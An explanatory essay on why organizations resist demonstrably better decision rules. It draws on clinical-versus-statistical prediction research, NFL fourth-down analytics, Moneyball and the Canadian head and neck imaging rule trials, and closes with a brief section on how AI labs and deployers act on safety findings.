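# Why organizations resist adopting demonstrably better decision rules, with lessons for AI safety practice

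## What is a better decision rule, and what does it take to adopt one?

A decision rule is a stated procedure that turns known facts about a case into a choice, such as "X-ray only if one of these signs is present". Hospitals, banks, parole boards and sports teams make decisions that such a rule could settle, and for about a century researchers have compared rules with the judgment of the people who normally decide. The rule often does better, but quite often the organization carries on as before, sometimes for decades, even though the evidence is public and the rule costs almost nothing to use. American football coaches kept kicking the ball away on fourth down, the last of a team's four attempts to advance it, for years after published calculations favored keeping it. Doctors have adopted some well-tested rules for ordering scans and ignored others.

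Parole offers one of the oldest examples. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which released prisoners would offend again. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offense and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favorable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more favorable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They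 also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone. After nearly seventy years of further comparisons, Grove and Meehl still described most professionals as forecasting by impression.

### What "demonstrably better" requires

A decision rule is demonstrably better than current practice when people agree on which outcome matters, someone has compared the two on similar cases, and the gain is larger than the error in estimating it. Any of these conditions can fail without anyone noticing.

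The way an outcome is judged can bias a comparison between a rule and experts. In a 1941 study by Wittman, a 30-item scale was used to forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and the psychiatric staff made their own forecasts. The scale was right about 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists were right about 52%. But the therapy staff decided at a meeting which patients had improved, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier forecasts influenced those ratings. The study would be worth little if this bias had favored the scale. Because it favored the psychiatrists, it doesn't explain the scale's lead.

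A fair comparison tests both methods on the same cases, gives the rule no more information than the people have, and requires a prediction from both in every case. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could "reserve judgment" on a hard case while the formula had to predict for everyone. Even in a fair comparison, a more accurate forecast may not lead to a better result for the patient or the parolee. A cluster randomized trial can test whether results improve. The experimenters randomly assign whole sites, such as hospitals, to a new practice or to usual practice, and then compare outcomes between the two groups.

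Suppose experts get 50 of 100 cases right and a formula gets 60 of another 100 right. The margin of error on that ten-point gap is roughly 14 points either way, so the gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 cases each, the margin shrinks to a little over four points, and the same gap is hard to attribute to luck. The formula should also be tested on cases that weren't used to build it, since a formula nearly always looks good on the data it was built from.

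### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl turned these scattered comparisons into a general question in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert should combine a fixed set of facts about a person by judgment, which he called the clinical method, or leave that to a formula or table. Meehl found about 20 studies and scored one for the clinicians. Grove and Meehl report that, after correcting a statistical error in that study, the formula did as well or better in all of them. In one of the early comparisons, which Sarbin published in 1943, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades after an interview, using aptitude, interest and personality tests and an eight-page personal record. The formula used only two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record, both of which the counselors also had. The counselors predicted as well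 as the formula for women and worse for men.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the 136 studies published in English since the 1920s that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, on subjects including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and business failure. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas did clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%. Recht cites 46% for the formulas, 48% about even and under 6% for the experts. An earlier summary of the same studies by Grove and Meehl counted 64 in favor of the formulas, 64 about even and 8 in favor of the experts. It counted a study for one side only when the gap was about as large as 60% accuracy against 50%.

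Nearly half the studies are ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less, which is reasonable but has no bearing on accuracy. The evidence very firmly supports the modest claim that the formula is seldom worse and fairly often a lot better. A lack of information is unlikely to explain the experts' results, because no study gave the formula more information than the clinician and most gave the clinician extra. Years of experience and training made little difference. The eight studies in which the formula did worse had nothing obvious in common. Grove and colleagues found that the experts did relatively worse when the material included an interview.

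Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had rated personality-test profiles as psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's own ratings. Every formula predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the clinician it copied, because it applied that clinician's weights the same way each time. The weights need little refinement, so a better rule can be as simple as Burgess's tally. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even formulas with equal weights beat intuition at predicting one number from others, although fitted weights did better still in Grove and Meehl's pooled data.

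Recht offers a more abstract reason. Sort the cases into groups whose recorded facts are identical, and let q be the share of a group in which the event happens. If the judges of the contest score forecasts by their average over all cases, the best forecast for a group depends only on q and the scoring method. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting p for everyone in a group gives an average score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose 20% of a group will reoffend. Forecasting 20% for each man gives an average score of 0.16. If an expert instead forecasts 0% for half of them and 40% for the other half, with no real information behind the split, the average score is 0.20.

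Anyone who agrees to score by averages has therefore almost agreed that predictions based on past rates will do best, so long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this metrical determinism and describes its limits. It applies to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable facts. Formulas also become less accurate as the population changes, and medical risk scores can remain unchanged for decades after they stop working well.

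The usual objection is that an expert can notice facts the formula leaves out. In Meehl's standard example, a professor who goes to the movies most Fridays has just broken a leg, so nobody should trust the formula that Friday. Grove and Meehl accept this case but point out that experts are not more accurate than formulas overall. Since the two are equally accurate where they agree, the experts' departures from the formula can't be right more often than wrong. Grove and Meehl concede that some good departures may be hidden among a larger number of careless ones, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

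### From a finding to changed practice

Acting on this evidence takes several steps. *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (Pathman and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes four of these steps for doctors: hearing of a recommendation, agreeing with it, deciding to follow it, and following it whenever it applies. The researchers mailed questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family doctors and pediatricians in nine US states, and about two thirds replied.

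| Step | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Acellular whooping cough vaccine for fourth and fifth doses |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreed with it | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Had decided to follow it | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Followed it regularly | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Similar shares of doctors ended up following the two recommendations, but the others dropped out at different stages. For hepatitis B, the largest drop came between deciding to follow the recommendation and doing so, while for whooping cough a good part of the drop came earlier, between agreeing with the recommendation and deciding to follow it. Agreement was not strictly necessary, since 11% of the doctors had decided to give the hepatitis B vaccine without agreeing that they should. These figures come from doctors' own reports, which probably overstate how well they follow the recommendations.

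Adoption here means that an organization regularly uses a rule in real decisions, not just that it knows or endorses the rule. Only the bottom row measures this, though Pathman and colleagues use the word "adoption" for the row above. A hospital that announces the rule or writes it into a manual without changing what its staff do has adopted it only on paper.

Low figures in the bottom row are common. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of 29 recommendations, and *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* (2024) cites adherence of only 35% from that review. Low uptake is not inevitable, however. The Swedish survey itself found that 76% of respondents regularly used a head-injury guideline that nobody had actively promoted. The guideline had no validated Scandinavian rival, and it was available on the web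 tool that doctors there use most.

Clinical psychology shows how a rule can fail at the first step. Grove and Meehl wrote that many psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers did not know that anyone had compared formulas with judgment, and they blamed poor training more than any other cause. Practitioners who know about the comparisons may still not believe the results. *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (Vrieze and Grove, 2009) asked 491 American clinical psychologists how they combined information. Of those who answered, 98% used judgment and 31% used formulas. The most common reason for avoiding formulas was a belief that the whole idea is conceptually misguided. Only 183 people replied, so the percentages are rough.

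Someone who accepts that a rule is better may still not adopt it. Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic and mechanical combination in psychological assessment*, surveyed and interviewed people who assess patients or job candidates in several Western countries. The assessors' main reasons for not using formulas were that none was available and that the people they answered to or worked with would not accept one. Adoption can also be blocked by a career incentive, the effect of a choice on the decision-maker's own job, pay or reputation, as distinct from its effect on the organization. Grove and Meehl imagine an office of 20 social workers who write reports for judges. If they learned that two of them could do the work as well with a formula, the other 18 would have good reason to find fault with it.

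Using the rule every time is harder than endorsing it. In a 2026 survey of 585 clinicians, *Clinicians' Practices and Attitudes Toward Depression Assessment*, 77% agreed that standardized, valid and reliable methods matter, yet 80% combined their information mainly by clinical judgment and 11% by statistical methods. The gap is somewhat narrower than it looks, because a clinician can use a standard questionnaire and then weigh the answers informally. In comments in the survey's supplement, *Mental Health Assessment Methods and Attitudes in Clinical Practices*, some clinicians complained about how long formal classification takes, and others thought an exact diagnosis had little bearing on treatment.

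The last step, which is not among Pathman's four, is keeping the rule after a bad result. Warfarin, a drug that thins the blood, prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but sometimes causes serious bleeding. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) found that a doctor whose patient bled on warfarin could become less likely to prescribe it to later patients. Harm that may have come from withholding the drug had no such clear effect. One bleed is very little evidence about whether the drug does more good than harm across hundreds of patients. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when someone made it. A related hazard is blame asymmetry, where people are blamed more for a bad result after an unusual choice than for the same result after the customary choice.

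Researchers have been slow to find out at which step adoption most often fails. *Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines?* (Cabana et al., 1999) reviewed 120 surveys of the obstacles doctors face, 70 of which asked about only one kind of obstacle.

### Safety findings and the people who can act on them

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A deployer is an organization that uses someone else's model, such as a hospital, bank or government agency. A safety finding is a research or test result implying that a lab or deployer should act differently to reduce harm. For example, a test might show that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but grants them in another language. Unlike Burgess's tally, this finding doesn't come with a rule, so somebody has to write one, perhaps "do not release a model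 that fails this test in any language we support". Labs put rules like this into safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. A lab may adopt its framework in practice or only on paper, and you can tell which by looking at what it does with its next model.

In the vaccine survey, the same doctor heard the recommendation, judged it, made the decision and gave the injection. In a large lab, different people usually do these things. Safety researchers tend to produce the finding or read it first, but often they can only recommend. The researchers who train the model can change its data or training method. Product managers can add a filter, withhold a feature or delay a launch, and security staff can restrict access. The chief executive can overrule all of them, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. If risk or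 safety staff have a direct reporting line to the chief executive or board, and don't answer to the managers whose work they check, their findings pass through fewer people before reaching someone who can act on them. Deployers have fewer options because they can seldom retrain the model. They can choose another one, narrow what their staff use it for, or require a person to check its output.

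## Why did football coaches ignore the fourth-down evidence for so long?

In American football, the team with the ball has four plays, or downs, to move it ten yards toward the opponent's goal line. If it succeeds, it gets four more. Carrying or catching the ball across the goal line is a touchdown, worth six points, and the team then gets a short kick that almost always adds a seventh. A team that gets close enough can instead kick the ball between two posts for a field goal, worth three points.

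On fourth down the coach has three options. The team can punt (kick the ball far down the field for the opponent to take over), attempt a field goal, or "go for it" (run an ordinary play to gain the yards it still needs). If that play fails, the opponent gets the ball at that spot, usually in a much better place than after a punt. "Fourth and 2 on the opponent's 30" means the team needs two more yards and is 30 yards from the goal line it is attacking.

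Coaches in the National Football League (NFL), the main professional league, usually kicked on fourth down. In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2006) asked whether they were right. He picked this decision because competition should have corrected any mistake. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of their jobs changed hands each year, the same choice came up in every game, and every team could see what its rivals did.

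### How Romer compared kicking with trying

A play can produce points, but it also leaves one team with the ball somewhere on the field, and that position has a value too. Romer measured it in points. A "situation" is a first down on a particular yard line, or a kickoff, the kick that hands the ball to the other team after a score. The value of situation i, or V(i), is how far a team with the ball there can expect to outscore an equally good opponent from then on:

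V(i) = average of [P + B × V(j)]

Here j is the next situation, P is the net points the team scores before reaching it, and B is 1 if the team still has the ball and −1 if the opponent has it.

Each value in the formula depends on the others, so you can solve it by repetition. You start with every value at zero, use real games to calculate the right-hand side for each situation, feed the results back in, and repeat until the values stop changing. In his July 2005 text, Romer uses a regression that gives the same answer. He used 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 games in the 1998 to 2000 seasons. He left out later quarters because a team that trails by two points near the end of a game needs a field goal and gains little from the extra points of a touchdown.

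A first down on a team's own 1-yard line came out at −1.6 points, which means the opponent can expect to do better from there. The value reaches zero around the team's own 15 and then rises by about a point every 18 yards. Receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points. Since a team that scores has to kick off, a field goal is worth a net 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4.

Romer estimated the value of kicking by averaging what followed 2,560 real kicks. Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to value those tries the same way, so he took 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what each would have been worth on fourth down. Away from the goal line, 64% of these plays succeeded with one yard to go and 44% with five. As a check, he compared his estimates with the results of 1,338 real fourth-down tries and found almost no difference on average.

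On fourth down in its own half, a team does better by going for it if it needs no more than about four yards. Around the opponent's 33-yard line, where field goals often miss and punts gain little ground, it should go for it even if it needs nine. At or inside the opponent's 5-yard line, it should always go for it.

Take fourth down on the opponent's 2-yard line, early in the game. A field goal is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points. A try for a touchdown succeeds about 45% of the time and is then worth 6.4. When it fails, the opponent has to start from its own 2-yard line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. The value of trying is therefore

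0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points,

or 1.3 more than the field goal. Each point early in a game adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so trying adds about 3. It would break even with only an 18% chance of success. Teams in Romer's sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

Over the whole field, the calculation favored going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. Of the 1,604 where it favored kicking, they went for it on nine. Better choices throughout a game would have added only about 2.1 percentage points to a team's chance of winning, or roughly one extra win every three seasons, which is hard to see in any one team's results.

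Coaches know things that an average leaves out, such as how good their kicker is. But teams went for it on only seven of the 512 fourth downs in their own half where going for it looked better. If coaches had been picking out the few good chances, their attempts should have gone much better than average, and they didn't. Romer also found no sign that failure demoralizes a team, since teams did about as well as usual after 636 very bad plays. He didn't find that points beyond the first three matter less, either. An early touchdown raised the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as a field goal did, slightly more than the ratio of seven points to three.

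Romer was left with two explanations. One is that coaches, owners or fans dislike a fall in the chance of winning more than they like a rise. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40, a punt leaves about a 51% chance of winning the game. Going for it raises that to 57% if it succeeds and lowers it to 47% if it fails, for an average of 53.3%. A coach would have to give the fall about three times as much weight as the rise to be indifferent between the two choices. The other explanation is that coaches want to win but rely on experience and intuition, which make them too cautious. Romer proposed that coaches' later decisions would show which explanation was right. Better data and computing would gradually move them toward the winning choice if error was the cause, but they would go on as before if it was preference.

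### A smaller gain and a slow decade

Trailing teams go for it more often, and they tend to be worse teams, so simply comparing the results of going for it and kicking is misleading. Derrick Yam and Michael Lopez therefore matched plays on which teams went for it with similar plays on which they kicked. Their benchmark was the New York Times' 4th Down Bot, a program that had posted a recommendation for every fourth down since 2013. Inside Science's *Math to Football Coaches* (2017) reported Yam's early result, that going for it raised a team's chance of winning by an average of 2.6%. In a 2019 study, Yam and Lopez estimated that a more aggressive strategy was worth about 0.4 wins per team per season.

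Lopez, who by then worked for the league, soon found a flaw in this estimate. *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (Lopez, 2019) explains that official records round the distance to a whole yard, so "fourth and 1" covers anything up to almost two yards. Tracking chips showed that teams that went for it on fourth and 1 typically needed 0.70 yards, while teams that kicked needed 0.98. The coaches were responding to the exact distance, which was missing from the data, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. For 2017 to 2019, the same method gave a gain of 0.35 wins a season with rounded distances and 0.22 with exact ones, so the coaches were still too cautious, but by less than their critics had thought. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) also found far fewer obvious decisions than earlier work had.

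Published counts of fourth-down attempts differ. For 2019, Anchorage Daily News' *The NFL's analytics movement has finally reached the sport's mainstream* gives 595, and ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) gives 609. The table follows Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), which counts every regular-season attempt, including desperate tries late in games. The last row comes from an Associated Press report published by Fox Sports, *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*, which appears to count attempts the same way. The per-game figures adjust for changes in the number of games.

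| Season | Attempts | Attempts per game, both teams | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 1.8 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 1.8 | 46% |
| 2024 | 766 | 2.8 | 57% |
| 2025, one week left | 837 | 3.3 | 55% |

Eight years after Romer's article, the total had not risen. In 2017, teams still made only 223 successful fourth-down tries, about as many as in 1994.

A small early change doesn't show in the totals. Football Perspective's *Coaches are still getting slightly better on 4th and 1* (2017) covers only fourth and 1 near midfield, in the first three quarters of close games, where caution is hardest to defend. Teams went for it 28% of the time from 1994 to 2004, 35% from 2005 to 2014, and more than 40% in 2015 and 2016. Some coaches were changing their minds, but the share of attempts rose by about one percentage point a year or less.

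Fourth-down attempts rose faster after 2017. On fourth-and-1, teams went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69% of the time early in the 2020 season, according to ProFootballTalk. Attempts then fell from 46.6 a week in 2021 to 42.3 in the first half of the 2022 season, according to theScore's *Inside the NFL's 4th-down numbers and this season's interesting trend*. But by 2024 teams were going for it where they had almost never tried before. In the first three quarters of games, they went for it 67 times from behind their own 40-yard line, compared with nine times in 1994. *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (Smith, October 2026) described a try by Detroit from its own 24-yard line late in a game, and Chicago's coach was going for it even more often than Detroit's.

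More attempts don't always mean better decisions. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* compared teams' choices from 2021 to 2025 with the football data company's own model. Seattle made the fewest attempts of any team but agreed with the model 79.8% of the time, second only to Buffalo at 81.2%. Dallas was lowest at 71.6%. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because kicking is the obvious choice on many fourth downs. In Romer's sample, a coach who always kicked would have agreed with the calculation 60% of the time, and the real coaches did so 64% of the time. The models and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that coaches have since closed perhaps a third of the gap to full agreement. Silver Bulletin's *The NFL has entered the Scorigami Era* (2025) gives coaches more credit, saying they are "finally nailing" these decisions.

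### What moved the coaches

The usual account begins with the Philadelphia Eagles, who won the Super Bowl in February 2018 after an aggressive season on fourth down. Experts told Anchorage Daily News that this was when many other teams decided to use statistical analysis in their decisions on the field. The timing fits the faster rise in fourth-down attempts, but not the slow rise before it. The Eagles had also led the league in fourth-down attempts in 2016, so they were using the strategy before the season in which they won the title.

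One championship is very weak evidence for a strategy that adds a third of a win per season, and coaches had ignored much better evidence for a decade. If the title persuaded them, outcome bias helped the better rule this time, but it could just as easily have hurt it. In January 2020 the Baltimore Ravens, who had won 14 of their 16 games, lost their first playoff game after failing twice on fourth and 1. Skeptics blamed analytics, but going for it on fourth down had enough support by then that teams did it even more often the next season.

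Better information was also necessary, but it can't have been enough. The 4th Down Bot offered free advice on every play from 2013, yet coaches went for it no more often in 2014 than they had twenty years earlier. Later, during the 2018 season, the league began giving every team detailed tracking data on all players, and teams built up their own analytics staffs. Joe Banner, a former Eagles executive who had set up the league's first known analytics department in the mid-1990s, described a head coach calling to ask what he should learn about analytics. Banner thought coaches had feared it as a threat to their power to decide. An analyst on the staff can explain a recommendation before the game and adapt it to the team's own players, which a public website can't do. Still, much of this account comes from people who sell data to teams or have long promoted its use, so they have reason to credit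 analytics for the change.

Imitation helps explain why the change was so slow and then so fast. Romer pointed out that if coaches suffer more for an unusual choice that fails than they gain from one that works, each has a reason to do what the others do. This incentive protects whatever is customary, so it can't explain why the custom was cautious to begin with. Once enough teams go for it on fourth down, the same incentive pushes the rest to follow, and a coach who punts on fourth and 1 has to explain himself. The teams that rushed to data companies after the Eagles' title were reportedly afraid of being left behind.

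Changes in the game itself account for some of the later rise. New kickoff rules in 2024, adjusted in 2025, moved the average starting position after a kickoff forward by more than five yards. By Romer's estimate of a point per 18 yards, that makes receiving a kickoff worth about 0.3 points more, so every score is worth slightly less to the team that then has to kick off. In the example on the 2-yard line, the advantage of trying grows only from 1.3 points to a little over 1.4, because a failed try involves no kickoff. The rules may have a larger effect by starting teams closer to midfield, so that they face more fourth downs in places where trying is the better choice. *2026 season has seen the most kickoff return yards ever* (Alper, 2026) reports a record for the first two weeks of a season, so the rules are still having an effect. Longer-range kickers reduce the advantage of trying, because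 they make field goals a better alternative.

None of this can explain the rise between 2017 and 2020, which came before the new rules. Better offenses can't explain most of it either. Going for it on fourth and 1 was already a good bet in 2014. Between then and 2024, according to Fox Sports, the success rate rose from 65% to 71%, while the share of these plays on which teams went for it rose from 42% to 71%.

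Coaches changed as data and analysis improved, as Romer predicted they would if they had been making a mistake. A fixed dislike of risk would not have produced this change. But a coach who cares mainly about keeping his job would also change once owners and fans stopped treating a failed try as reckless, even if he had learned nothing new, so the change doesn't settle Romer's question. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the attitude to risk that best fits coaches' choices from 2014 to 2022. Coaches chose as if they ranked each option by one of its poorer outcomes instead of its average, and this caution eased over time. The method assumes that coaches choose well given their attitude to risk, so it can't distinguish caution from error.

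### Why baseball's hiring market moved sooner

A similar finding in baseball appears to have changed players' pay within about a year. On-base percentage measures how often a batter reaches base, while slugging percentage gives more weight to hits that gain more bases. Michael Lewis's 2003 book *Moneyball* described how the Oakland Athletics, a team with little money, won games by hiring players who were good at reaching base, a skill other teams undervalued.

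Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, estimated how much each skill added to a player's pay in each year from 1999 to 2004 and compared this with how much it added to his team's wins. In their figures for the first four years, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Moneyball Confirmed*, an extra 0.1 of slugging went with roughly 23 to 36% higher pay. The same increase in on-base percentage went with between 1% less and 15% more pay, and none of the on-base effects was statistically significant. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* recounts that teams no longer underpaid for on-base skill in the first season after *Moneyball* came out.

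Later researchers disagree about how solid this correction was. *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer* (Audette, 2020) reproduced the original results but found reason to doubt that they hold in newer data. Baseball Prospectus describes a follow-up with a longer run of data that confirmed a quick shift, but only in part of the market. *Moneyball and the Baseball Players' Labor Market*, by Holmes, Simmons and Berri, examined free agents signing new contracts and found no lasting change in what teams paid for on-base skill. Oakland was also using the statisticians' findings before Lewis wrote about them, so measuring from 2003 makes the correction look faster than it was.

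If the market did move that quickly, a likely reason is that a few teams that recognize an undervalued skill can bid up its price for everyone, even if most general managers, the executives who hire players, remain unconvinced. Fourth-down decisions have no such price, so the league's rate of going for it rises only when many coaches separately change what they do. A baseball team that ignores on-base percentage also loses particular players to its rivals, while a football coach who punts when he should go for it loses a few percentage points of his chance to win, and nobody can identify a game he lost because of it.

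People can also assign blame more easily for a fourth-down call than for signing a player. A general manager signs a player in private, over weeks, and many things affect how the player turns out. A coach makes the fourth-down call in seconds in front of a full stadium, and everyone sees the result almost at once. Banner thought coaches avoid risk because they are "the face of each decision". Football's history fits this explanation, since front offices, which handle hiring, used such data before coaching staffs did. Privacy doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. Sandholtz and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes to risk also affect how NFL teams choose new players in the annual draft.

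## Why do doctors take up some validated decision rules and not others?

The reasons football coaches began going for it more often on fourth down are still partly guesswork, because nobody has run a randomized trial of a campaign to persuade them. Researchers have run that kind of trial on doctors. In the early 2000s, a team based in Ottawa promoted two of its own decision rules, one for neck injuries and one for head injuries, in the same way in the same Canadian emergency departments. Imaging fell among doctors who got the neck campaign but rose among those who got the head campaign.

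### How a clinical decision rule is made

A clinical decision rule combines at least three facts from a patient's history, examination or simple tests into advice on what to do next. The Canadian CT Head Rule is for adults who have had a blow to the head and briefly lost consciousness, memory or their bearings, but who are now alert or nearly so. Computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays, can show whether the brain is bleeding. More than 90% of these scans show no important injury, and each one costs money and exposes the patient to radiation. Under the rule, a patient needs a scan if any one of these is present:

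- **High risk of needing brain surgery:** a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale two hours after the injury (the scale runs from 3 to 15, and 15 is fully alert); a suspected open or depressed skull fracture; any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull; vomiting at least twice; age 65 or over.
- **Medium risk of a brain injury that a scan would show:** no memory of the half hour or more before the blow; a dangerous cause, such as being hit by a car or falling more than three feet or five stairs.

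The team derived its neck rule, the Canadian C-Spine Rule, by a similar route, which *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* sets out. Between 1996 and 1999, doctors at ten hospitals examined 8,924 patients and recorded 20 findings for each one before any X-ray. Where possible, a second doctor examined the patient independently. The team kept findings that went with injury and on which the two doctors agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa above 0.6:

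kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors agree on 90% of patients and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. This step removes signs that predict injury but that doctors can't judge consistently. A statistical program then picks the finding that best separates injured from uninjured patients, splits the group on it, and repeats this within each part. In the finished rule, described in *The Canadian C-Spine Rule for Radiography in Alert and Stable Trauma Patients* (2001), doctors last check whether low-risk patients can turn their head 45 degrees each way.

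The neck rule flagged all 151 patients with an important injury, so its sensitivity (the share of injured patients it identifies) was 100%. Its specificity (the share of uninjured patients it exempts from imaging) was only 42.5%. The team accepted many needless X-rays to avoid missing a broken neck. Still, doctors following the rule would have imaged 58.2% of these patients instead of 76.5%.

The next step is validation on new patients. The team built the head rule on 3,121 people and tested it on another 2,707, where it again caught every important injury. Because so few of the new patients had such an injury, the true sensitivity could have been as low as 91%. Doctors who followed the rule strictly would have scanned 62.4% of the patients. The neck rule caught 99% of injuries in 8,283 new patients, with a predicted imaging rate of 55.9%.

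Only a trial in ordinary practice can show whether doctors will use an accurate rule and order fewer scans because of it. Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, say that doctors never use most decision rules and attribute this to inadequate testing. Doctors' stated willingness to use a rule is a weak predictor of whether they will use it. *Adherence to the Canadian CT Head Rule in a Nova Scotian Emergency and Trauma Center* cites a survey from before the head rule existed, in which 97% of Canadian emergency physicians said they would consider using such a rule.

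### One campaign, two results

Both were cluster randomized trials in 12 emergency departments, half of them in teaching hospitals. The team paired hospitals with similar imaging rates and randomly assigned one from each pair to the campaign. It then compared a year of ordinary practice with the year of the campaign.

Emergency doctors at the chosen hospitals agreed as a group to follow the rule. They received articles, pocket cards, posters and a one-hour teaching session. To order imaging, a doctor had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it, and the imaging department was not supposed to proceed otherwise. The other six hospitals received no instructions, and their doctors didn't know they were in a study.

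| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate, campaign hospitals | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Imaging rate, control hospitals | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Significance of the difference | p < 0.001 | p = 0.16 |
| Imaging requests with the form completed | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| Imaging ordered although the doctor read the rule as negative | 40 of 1,672 forms | 141 of 909 forms |
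| Important injuries among patients with usable forms | 23 of 1,444 | 88 of 897 |

Neck imaging fell at all six campaign hospitals and rose at all six controls, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. The team then withdrew the forms and reminders and collected data for another year without telling the hospitals. The imaging rate stayed at 53.1% at the campaign hospitals and rose to 61.7% at the controls. By then the campaign hospitals' doctors were ordering imaging as if they followed the rule out of habit.

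Head scans rose at all six campaign hospitals and at four of the controls. The rise was about twice as large with the campaign as without it, but the p-value of 0.16 means a gap this big would turn up about one time in six if the campaign had no effect. With only six pairs of hospitals, one or two unusual hospitals can change the result. One campaign hospital saw almost twice as many patients as before and scanned 94% of them, while one control tripled its rate from an unusually low 22%. The trial provides no evidence that the campaign reduced scanning and only weak evidence that it increased it. However, Morgenstern (2023), in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, thinks the rule itself has done harm.

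The head rule failed even though it was accurate. It caught all 88 important brain injuries on the usable forms, and the team found no missed injuries at any hospital in either trial.

### Why necks and not heads?

Stiell's team wrote that the reason was unclear. They suggested, correctly, that the medical condition itself changed how doctors responded to the campaign, but they did not explain how.

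Part of the explanation is that the head trial had almost no room to reduce scanning. The team had expected the hospitals to be scanning about 80% of patients, but the campaign hospitals began at 62.8%, and strict use of the rule would have produced 62.4%. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients with mild traumatic brain injuries in Australian emergency care departments*, a trial protocol, makes the same point. Seven of the head trial's 12 hospitals had helped to develop or test the rule, so some of their doctors may already have been following it. The neck trial had slightly more room, about six percentage points. Its largest fall in imaging, to 42.7%, came at three community hospitals that had taken no part in the earlier neck research.

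A low starting point explains why head scans didn't fall, but not why they rose by 13 points. Stiell's team suggested that the rise might have corrected too little scanning at some hospitals, but strict use of the rule would have left the rate near 62%, and it reached 76%. The team also pointed to a general drift toward more scanning as emergency departments grew more crowded and scanners easier to reach. Imaging did rise at the control hospitals, but by about the same amount in both trials (6.1 points for necks and 6.7 for heads), so the drift doesn't explain why the neck campaign reduced imaging and the head campaign didn't.

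The head criteria also weren't much harder to apply. Doctors read the neck rule correctly 82.9% of the time and the head rule 82.5%. But they were less willing to accept the head rule's answer, overriding a negative reading on 16% of head forms compared with 2% of neck forms. Without the 141 extra head scans from these overrides, the scan rate at the campaign hospitals would have been roughly 67%, so the overrides account for most of the rise.

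In both trials, the emergency doctor ordered the imaging and the radiology staff were meant to enforce the form. Technicians were not always comfortable refusing a doctor, and many requests went through with incomplete forms. In interviews after the head trial, many doctors said they could easily get around the rule without consequences. Some had also expected the hospital's trauma service to order a head scan even if they did not, which would make their restraint pointless.

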